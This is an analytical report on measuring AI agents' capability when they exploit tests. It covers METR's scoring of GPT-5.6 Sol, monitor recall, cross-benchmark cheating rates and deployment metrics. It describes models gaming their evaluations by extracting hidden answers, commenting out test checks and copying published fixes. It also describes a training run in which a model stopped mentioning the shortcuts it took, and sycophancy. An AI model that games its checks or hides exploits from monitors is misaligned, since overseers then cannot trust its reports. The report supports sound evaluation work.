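Users also reward agreement. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* attributes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, to fine-tuning on human feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

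*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 1,600 people. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. But they rated its answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the company's usual evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it, so more ratings of the same kind would not have caught the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt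 slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the positive results.

Correcting for flattery is harder than correcting for length. A word count measures length, but when the user is right, a flattering answer and a correct one both agree with the user. A test can tell them apart only when the user is wrong, so it has to include such cases on purpose, like the patients with mistaken diagnoses in Wong and colleagues' training environment.

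### Which preferences to keep

A good objection to treating all of this as bias is that people do care about style, and an answer that is easier to read or copy is better for them. Adjusting a score until style has no influence would ignore something users want.

The Qwen team's records of engineers using a coding assistant give some support to this view. A model labelled 20% of the engineers' replies after the opening request as negative and 3.5% as positive. In one reply, the engineer asked for a few paragraphs instead of a heavily divided answer, and in another for output that could be copied. But the engineers complained about style much less often than about faulty work. Poor communication accounted for 2.1% of the negative replies and slowness or a roundabout approach for 4.9%, while errors in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6%.

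The labelling model also labelled 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations as reasonable. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on user feedback, but the figure rests on one language model's labels, and the engineers were unusually well placed to judge because they could run the code. Someone who asks about a symptom or a quarrel often can't check the answer and has little but its tone and length to go on.

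## Counting exploited attempts, detected and undetected

An evaluator who catches an agent using an exploit can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success because the grader accepted it, or drop it from the data. For one model released in 2026, this choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

### The 50% time horizon

The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR paid professionals who were new to the project to complete most of the tasks as quickly as they could. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning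 and cybersecurity.

If a task takes a person time t, METR models the agent's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR chooses the h and β that make

Σ w · [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

as large as possible. The sum runs over the tasks, S is the share of attempts at a task that passed, and w gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

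An exploited attempt affects the result through S, which falls for that task if the evaluator counts the attempt as a failure and rises if the evaluator counts it as a success. If the evaluator discards the attempt, S depends only on the remaining attempts, and a task with none left drops out of the sum.

The horizon is very sensitive to results on long tasks because the curve is shallow. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. These values give a β of about 0.6 in the formula, so the predicted success rate falls only from 50% on 12-hour tasks to 40% on 24-hour tasks. An extra 10 points of success on the longest tasks can therefore double the horizon.

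### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for more by hand. Several people check the flagged runs before METR changes a score.

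The table compares the three results with those of other models. The figures for o1, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 40 minutes | |
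| GPT-5 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploits counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploits discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploits counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts exploits as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a slightly shorter time horizon than Opus 4.6. If they count as successes, its horizon is more than 20 times as long as Opus 4.6's. Changing the scoring rule for this one model makes a bigger difference than the 14 months of progress between OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026), when the horizon grew 18-fold.

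Other choices in the analysis matter much less. When METR tried a range of reasonable curves on Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it by 40%, to a little over 7 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30, so the two higher estimates are extrapolations. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Any undetected exploits would have inflated those scores, so the scores are better evidence that the model was not far ahead than that it had caught up. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

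The difficulty extends beyond one model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Why discarding exploits distorts the score

Discarding exploited attempts neither punishes nor rewards the exploit, but it works only if those attempts, done honestly, would have gone about as well as the others. However, models tend to exploit tests where honest work is hardest. Wong and colleagues saw this in training, where exploits took over more often on hard problems. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's exploited attempts, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks.

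The fitted curve accounts for a task's length, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. That is a success rate of roughly 50%. Suppose a similar model used exploits on every task in the third it could not do. Discarding those attempts would leave the other two thirds and raise the success rate to about 75%, with no change in what the model can do honestly.

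The same thing can happen within a single task. For example, a model might be able to pass 30 of 100 attempts at a set of 16-hour tasks honestly, but use an exploit to pass 50. In the first row of the table below, it uses the exploit only in attempts that would otherwise have failed. In the second row, it uses the exploit in a random half of its attempts, including some that it could have passed honestly.

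| When the model uses the exploit | Honest ability | Counted as failures | Discarded | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when it would have failed | 30% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| At random | 30% | 15% | 30% | 65% |

Counting exploited attempts as failures gives the correct score in the first case but half the correct score in the second. Discarding them gives the correct score in the second case but twice the correct score in the first. An evaluator can't choose between the two rules without knowing why the model used the exploit.

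Because the curve is shallow, a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the time horizon. With a curve of Opus 4.6's slope, the rates in the first row would give a time horizon of about 4 hours if exploits are counted as failures, 31 hours if they are discarded and 160 hours if they are counted as successes. METR's actual estimates come from fitting many tasks at once, but they have a similar spread.

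Discarding the exploited passes changes an ordinary benchmark score from C to C/(1 − X). This equals the honest score only if the recovery rate is also C/(1 − X), meaning that the model can solve the tasks it exploited as often as it solved the rest.

Opus 4.8 Max came close to meeting this condition in Cursor's audit. Discarding its exploited passes gives 32.2/45.1, or about 71%, and the sealed rerun gave 73.0%. But some of its attempts copied the fix and still failed. Discarding those too would raise the score to between 75% and 95%, depending on how many attempts found the fix both online and in the project history.

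### Bounds on honest ability

Evaluators can avoid choosing a rule by reporting a range. If a model keeps its clean passes and its failures when the exploits are gone, its honest score is C plus whatever share of X it recovers. That share cannot be less than none or more than all, so

C ≤ honest score ≤ C + X.

For Opus 4.8 Max, the bounds are about 32% and 87%, and the sealed score of 73% lies between them. We can learn little about the model from a range this wide.

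The width of the range is X, so the bounds are most useful when exploits are rare. The bounds can also show when a comparison between two models is unresolved. On all three of the Qwen team's benchmarks, the range for the Qwen-Turbo trained with a monitor lies inside the range for the one trained without. On SWE-bench Verified, the range is 65.0% to 65.7% with the monitor and 36.5% to 77.8% without it.

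The upper bound can be too low if trying to exploit a shortcut keeps the model from passing some tasks honestly. An agent that spends its time looking for a published fix and never finds it fails the task, though it might have solved it by working on it. Scores also vary by chance between runs, which can move a score past either bound.

More seriously, the lower bound holds only if the evaluator has found every exploit, so METR's 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate only to the extent that its reviewers caught them.

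### What detection errors do to the clean score

A monitor's recall is the share of exploited passes that it catches. Call this d, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of honest passes that it wrongly flags. The honest passes that survive the monitor contribute (1 − f)C to the reported clean score, and the exploits it misses contribute (1 − d)X. So

reported clean score = (1 − f)C + (1 − d)X.

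Take a model with a true clean score of 50 and 30 points of exploited passes, which make a headline score of 80.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Reported clean score | Reported exploited passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 0% | 53 | 27 |
| 50% | 0% | 65 | 15 |
| 90% | 10% | 48 | 32 |
| 50% | 10% | 60 | 20 |

When the monitor's recall drops from 90% to 50% and the model's behavior stays the same, the reported clean score rises by 12 points and the reported exploits fall by almost half. A developer who replaced a good monitor with a poor one between two releases could easily mistake this for progress. Clean scores from two companies with different monitors are hard to compare for the same reason.

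Real monitors can be this inaccurate. Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-235B judge initially had 67% recall and 3.5% false alarms. If those rates also held on passing attempts alone, using the judge would give a clean score of about 58 for the model in the table.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them. Writing H for the headline score and rearranging the formula gives

C = (reported clean score − (1 − d)H) / (d − f).

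With a reported score of 65, a headline score of 80, recall of 50% and no false alarms, this gives (65 − 40)/0.5 = 50, the true value. But an evaluator who believed the same monitor had 90% recall would get about 63. To estimate recall, the evaluator needs known exploits, and a monitor will probably do better on those than on ones nobody has thought of yet. The correction also becomes unstable as d approaches f, the point at which the monitor is no better than chance.

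The best balance between missed exploits and false alarms depends on the purpose. *EvilGenie* (2025) modifies programming problems so that models can easily get around the tests, then compares ways of detecting these exploits: held-out tests, language models acting as judges and checks for edits to the test files, alongside human review. It finds that the automated methods differ in how well they suit correcting a score and finding every exploit for study. A likely reason, given the formula, is that missed exploits do no harm to a score if about as many false alarms offset them, whereas someone collecting examples needs high recall and can discard false alarms later.

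### Why CAISI calls its rates lower bounds

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many records of past evaluations for people to read, so it built a tool to search them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Three language models each receive the full record of an attempt, a list of known exploits for that benchmark, the original grade and information about the intended solution. Each model reports any exploits it finds, with a reason and a confidence from 1 to 10, and can mark an exploit as the direct cause of the success. CAISI averages the models' confidence scores and reports only detections that average at least 5.

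Hamin and Edelman give the share of all records in which cheating led to a successful solution:

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Commented out checks in the tests | 0.2% |
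| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server instead of using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

CAISI labels every rate a lower bound, which is reasonable because its count leaves out any exploit that the reviewers missed or were unsure about. In the formula's terms, CAISI reports roughly dX, where d is unknown.

False alarms inflate the exploit count, and they matter most when exploits are rare. If half of the attempts on a benchmark are honest passes, wrongly flagging 1% of them adds half a percentage point to the reported exploit rate, which is more than the 0.3% total CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified. That 0.3% is a lower bound only if false alarms are very uncommon, which may be why CAISI used several reviewers and a confidence threshold.

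These rates are far below the 63% of successful attempts in which Cursor's auditor found a copied fix. The gap does not necessarily mean that CAISI's tool missed most of the exploits, because the two teams used different benchmarks, models and harnesses. CAISI published its figures in late 2025, before Opus 4.8 existed. Cursor also hid the result of each attempt from its auditor, so a pass could not make an attempt look more suspicious. CAISI's reviewers saw the grade, but they also had the official solution, which should make copying easier to recognise.

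Some exploits can be detected without reading a record of the attempt. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Held-out tests then use the same features in combination, as a real user would. An agent that has built the features properly should do well on both sets, but one that has only found a way to pass the visible tests should do much worse on the held-out ones. This comparison doesn't require a list of known exploits, but the gap between the two scores also includes ordinary bugs, because a program written without exploits can still fail when features interact.

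### When a model stops mentioning its exploits

Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Their recall depends on whether the model keeps writing down what it is doing, which training can change.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during the run, while solution features associated with exploits became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details, and *Vincent Cheng's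 Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model used 100 exploits at the start and that the 26% increase applies to their number. It would have mentioned about 89 of them and left 11 unmentioned. At the end it would have used 126, mentioning about 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. A monitor that caught only the mentioned exploits would show a 10% improvement, even though unmentioned exploits had quadrupled. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement.

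In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, Google found that the model mentioned exploits about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model's failure to mention exploits in the other run, though the evidence is one small run and one comparison.

Google's stated policy, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. OpenAI follows a similar practice with written reasoning, which METR found reassuring in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved often but fairly openly, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected exploits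 is good news only if recall, the share of exploits that are detected, has not also fallen.

Developers can also try to raise recall by training a model to admit what it is doing. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. They first trained one model to acknowledge when such hints influenced it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward all their models for giving the hinted wrong answers, with kinds of hint that the first stage had not included.

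| Training before reinforcement learning | Influence of the hint acknowledged | Undetected exploits, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 88% |
| Training to resist the hints | 1% | 99% |
| Training to acknowledge the hints | 94% | 6% |

Undetected exploits are those a model does not acknowledge, so dividing the last column by the unacknowledged share gives a rough exploit rate, which is nearly 100% for all three models. Training to acknowledge hints therefore seems to have made exploits easier to detect but no rarer. If an evaluator counted acknowledged exploits as failures, the clean score would be nearly accurate for the model trained this way, but almost every exploit by the other two would pass as honest work.

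## Exploit rates and capability across released models

Several evaluators have measured exploit rates across released models, and some of the most capable models have the lowest rates. If avoiding exploits made models less capable, the models that exploit tests least should tend to score lowest. But the evidence against such a tradeoff is weaker than it appears, partly because the evaluators set different tasks and counted different things.

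### Two broad rankings

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks tests agents in 25 scenarios and records how often they score well through a loophole without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had rates of 4.1%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

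TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for an exploit rate very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent with a rate of 4.1% and 20 chances a day would cheat at least once on more than half of all days. At 0.8%, it would cheat on about one day in seven.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) plant ways to cheat in tasks from ten categories. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the answer. The instructions make clear that the task tests visual and geographic knowledge, but they don't mention the file. Most tasks likewise don't forbid using the planted material. Phan and colleagues argue that an interviewer doesn't list every way to cheat either, and that a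 ban would reveal what the test is about.

A model is allowed to notice the clue, but trying to read the answer usually counts as cheating, in some categories even if the attempt fails. In one run, after seven of its protein designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the colleague's file in its next command.

The overall rate is the average of the ten categories. One of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's view, and the rest count cheating attempts. The table shows the overall rate and three of the categories.

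| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Knowledge work | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
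| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

GPT-6 Sol has one of the higher overall exploit rates, but it never searched for the published fix in the software tasks. Someone choosing a coding agent would rank these models quite differently from someone choosing a research assistant. The ranking also changes quickly. On 22 September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that Astra had the lowest rate, at 48.2%. Opus 5.5 has since entered the table at 11%.

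### Cyber tasks and programming problems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models narrower tasks with explicit limits. Each model had to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string, and was allowed to attack only certain targets. AISI used a language model to flag cheating, and checked this monitor against examples that people had found. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

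Each of the five models cheated in some of its 475 runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that training methods, including alignment training, matter a lot.

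*EvilGenie* uses 154 hard programming problems. The agent gets a folder with the problem, most of the tests and the script that runs them. It can read or edit everything in the folder, so it can write the expected answers into its program or change the tests. The table covers the 145 problems whose tests are fair. A heuristic solution, such as a program that always prints 0 for large inputs, works on many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem.

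| Agent | Honestly solved | Exploit | Heuristic solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0% |

On the nine problems whose tests reject some correct answers, the agents' exploit rates were 44%, 33% and 22%. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but exploits were clearly more common when an honest solution could fail the tests.

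The researchers used GPT-5 to judge which solutions were exploits, and on the fair problems they found one false alarm and no missed exploits. Held-out tests were less accurate at identifying exploits. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, seven were exploits, three were heuristics and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Two of Claude's three exploits on fair problems failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to passing solutions would have missed them. A check for changes to the test files also flagged correct solutions from Gemini, because it deleted the files after those solutions had passed. Judges may be less accurate on larger software projects, where it is harder to tell what an honest solution looks like.

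### The rates beside capability scores

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 50 professional tax assignments, and an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the grading rubric. Its results cover four of the models in CheatBench.

| Model | Tax attempts passed | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 46% | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | 11% | 4.1% |
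| Grok 4.7 | 5.0% | 78% | 50.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% | 47% | 0.8% (version 6.2) |

Opus 5.5 has a high tax score and the lowest rate on CheatBench, so a capable model can also rarely exploit shortcuts. But Fable 5.1 has almost the same tax score and about four times the CheatBench rate. Astra and Grok also have similar tax scores but very different exploit rates.

Astra looks much stronger on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) found that Astra's code worked on 82.1% of real-world programming tasks, compared with 87.2% for Fable 5.1. The review flagged 16 of Astra's attempts as possible cheating but cleared all of them, which fits Astra's 0% in CheatBench's software category.

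Other comparisons suggest that older or less heavily trained models exploit shortcuts less. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models with more aggressive reasoning training took more shortcuts, and in Cursor's study closing the leaks lowered Opus 4.8's score far more than Opus 4.6's. In *EvilGenie*, however, exploit rates fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models and showed no significant trend over time across all developers.

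The low exploit rates at the top of Gray Swan's ranking are a recent result from a few developers, not part of a general rule that stronger models exploit less.

### Why a strong, restrained model doesn't settle the cost

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, so it largely separates models by developer, and developers differ in computing budgets, training data, methods and much else. A company with more resources may build a stronger model and also spend more on preventing exploits. If those measures lowered its model's score on a coding test by 3 points, a comparison with a rival that was 15 points behind anyway would not reveal the loss. Measuring the loss requires two versions of one model, trained with and without the measures and tested where neither can cheat.

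The capability scores may also include undetected exploits, which would inflate the scores of the models that exploit most. METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the effect can be.

Stronger models also face fewer tasks that they can't solve without an exploit. Suppose two agents try an exploit on 40% of the tasks they can't solve and never on the others. If one can solve half of the tasks and the other can solve 90%, their exploit rates are 20% and 4%, even though both try exploits equally often on tasks they can't solve.

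This may explain much of the difference between two of the agents in *EvilGenie*. Claude Code's exploit rate was three times that of Codex, but Claude Code also left far more problems unsolved. Of the fair problems that each agent did not solve honestly, Claude Code exploited 3 of 84 (3.6%) and Codex exploited 1 of 33 (3.0%). These counts are tiny, but they show how a threefold gap can almost disappear when only these problems are counted. *EvilGenie* similarly warns that the exploit rates of Anthropic's models may be falling simply because exploits have moved to tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

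*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) offers more direct evidence that difficulty matters. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times per task. The models could read the code but not change it. Gui blocked the network and removed all later commits, so there was no answer to find. Most of the models looked for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the history for later commits, then git's internal storage, and then the rest of the disk.

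The models attempted exploits most often on the hardest tasks, which Gui identified by how much rewards varied between repeated runs. Only two tasks drew no exploit attempts. One was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a missing file type to a list. Gui chose tasks hard enough to trigger exploits, so the models would probably attempt fewer in everyday work.

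CheatBench partly removes the advantage of being able to solve more tasks, because several of its checkers reject all honest work. The writing checker accepts only text that matches another candidate's story, and every valid entry in the drawing competition stays in sixth place. Opus 5.5 cheated in 0% of attempts in both categories, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 100%. Greater skill at writing or drawing can't explain that gap, so these models seem to differ in how readily they cheat. But because no honest answer can pass these checks, the results don't show how much, if at all, Opus 5.5's restraint reduced its ability.

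### How the definition changes the rate

The Astra family has an exploit rate of 47% on CheatBench and 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker, and the Fable family has rates of 46% and 4.1%. The tracker used newer versions, so some of the difference may be real improvement. But Opus 5.5's rate is also lower on the tracker, at 4.1% compared with 11% on CheatBench, even though both used the same version.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as cheating. Several CheatBench categories count an agent as cheating if it reads the first few lines of an answer file, even if it reports this and then does its own work. Gray Swan describes the exploit as getting the score without doing the task, so an agent that looked at the answer but completed the task itself would not seem to qualify.

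Unstated rules matter too. Phan and colleagues repeated their tests with one of two short reminders added to the prompt:

| Reminder in the prompt | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 46% | 37% | 75% |
| Do your own work | 4% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Don't cheat | 3% | 13% | 17% | 59% |

Adding two words brings Astra's rate close to its successor's on Gray Swan's tracker, while Gemini's remains high on both. A test with explicit rules mostly measures whether a model obeys them. CheatBench also measures whether a model infers unstated rules, and Astra seems much better at obeying stated rules than at inferring unstated ones. The wording of the goal can also matter. In a separate chess test, Astra's rate of consulting a chess engine fell from 90% to 15% when Phan and colleagues replaced a request to beat the best chess programs with one to show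 chess ability against other players.

Evaluators also define exploits differently within a single kind of task. If *EvilGenie* counted heuristic solutions as exploits, Claude Code's rate would rise from 2.1% to 22.8%, while Codex's would rise only from 0.7% to 1.4%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of security challenges, counts failed attempts to cheat and probing of the test infrastructure, whereas CAISI's 0.3% rate on Cybench includes only cheating that led to a solution.

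How much Claude Opus 4.8 appears to cheat depends on what counts as cheating. Gui reports only one flagged action by the model, inspecting installed packages in a task about a broken build, and considers it ordinary engineering. Gui also treats browsing the full history with a routine command and reproducing a fix from memory as honest. By contrast, *Recall not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) lists recalling a published patch as one of two cheating mechanisms found in tests of Opus 4.8 and two other models.

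Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users had reported. Yet Cursor's auditor found that Opus 4.8, which Gui also tested, had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, mostly from the web. Different definitions can't fully explain the disagreement, because Gui would have counted an attempt to fetch the fix online and saw none. The two studies also used different harnesses, prompts and tasks, and the harness alone can have a large effect. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general one, its average cheating rate, excluding sycophancy, rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

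## Choosing the metric for a deployment decision

A developer preparing to release a model may have a headline score, a clean score, a sealed score and an exploit rate, and a different version of the model may do best on each. Which measure to act on depends on what the model will do and who bears the consequences when it fails.

### Will the shortcut exist in use?

When a company has an outdated copy of a library, an agent that finds the published fix for a bug has done the job. A bug in code the company wrote last week has no published fix. An open test on old bugs, where the agent can look up fixes, therefore predicts how it will do on outdated libraries, while a sealed test is a better guide to how it will do on new code.

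A buyer may have both kinds of work. If s is the share of bugs with a fix that the agent can find and may use, a rough estimate of its success rate is

s × open score + (1 − s) × sealed score.

In Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, the choice of harness changes which of two models ranks first. In the standard harness, Composer 2.5 scored 79.15% and GPT-5.4 (at its "xhigh" effort setting) scored 79.00%. In the sealed harness, they scored 71.60% and 75.20%. The two models' estimated scores are equal at s = 0.96, so Composer is the better choice only for a buyer who could look up more than 96% of the fixes. GPT-5.4's sealed lead of 3.6 points is about 11 tasks out of 300, so a rerun could move the break-even point substantially.

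The same reasoning applies to a bird classifier. If the background will still predict the label after deployment, it is a legitimate clue, and the break-even q is how reliable it has to be.

CAISI sets internet access by the type of task. It now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but in security evaluations it lets models install packages and visit a list of approved sites, because it had seen them consult documentation and other legitimate references. It warns that overly strict rules can make an evaluation understate what a model could do in a realistic setting. On CVE-Bench, which is built on known software vulnerabilities, CAISI used to forbid models from looking up additional information about the vulnerability. Models may now download the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but still may not look up detailed analyses or attack code.

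### The value of an exploited pass

Suppose an honest pass is worth 1, a failure is worth 0 and an exploited pass is worth g. The average value of an attempt is then

C + gX.

Setting g to 1 gives the headline score, and setting it to 0 gives the clean score. By the averages in *The Verification Horizon*, Qwen-Turbo scores 40.2 + 28.6g when trained without a monitor and 60.5 + 0.6g when trained with one. The unmonitored model scores higher only if g is above about 0.73. This threshold is 0.68 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 0.70 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench Pro.

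| Value of an exploited pass, g | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| 0 | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| −1 | 11.7 | 60.0 |
| −2 | −16.9 | 59.4 |

If the exploit won't be available in deployment, g equals the recovery rate, r, and the rule gives the sealed score. If the agent can copy fixes for a share s of its work, g becomes s + (1 − s)r. At a recovery rate of 20%, the unmonitored Qwen-Turbo would be the better model only if it could copy fixes for about two-thirds of its work.

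A negative g represents hidden damage. For example, an agent that comments out a failing check delivers faulty code that passes its tests. If such a fault does five times as much harm as an honest repair does good, and reviewers catch 60% of these faults in time, then g is −0.4 × 5 = −2. The unmonitored model does more harm than good whenever g is below about −1.4, so it does in this case.

With Qwen-Turbo, a negative g only widens the monitored model's lead. But it can reverse a decision when the model that exploits more also has the higher clean score. Suppose one agent has 62 points of clean passes and 10 of exploited passes, and another has 60 and 1. The first has higher headline and clean scores, but the second is the better choice if g is below −0.22, meaning that an exploited pass does more than about 22% as much harm as an honest pass does good.

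Using a single g assigns the same value to copying a good fix and deleting a test, so a developer whose monitor records the type of exploit should value each type separately. The rule also relies on a judgement of g, which is often uncertain. But the break-even value doesn't depend on that judgement, and it is usually easier to decide whether g is above or below 0.73 than to estimate g itself.

### What a clean pass is worth

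Even when a model takes no shortcuts, its benchmark score may overstate how many of its patches are usable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some rejected patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug.

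The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not claim to have found a basic limit on the agents' ability. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may well differ for current models.

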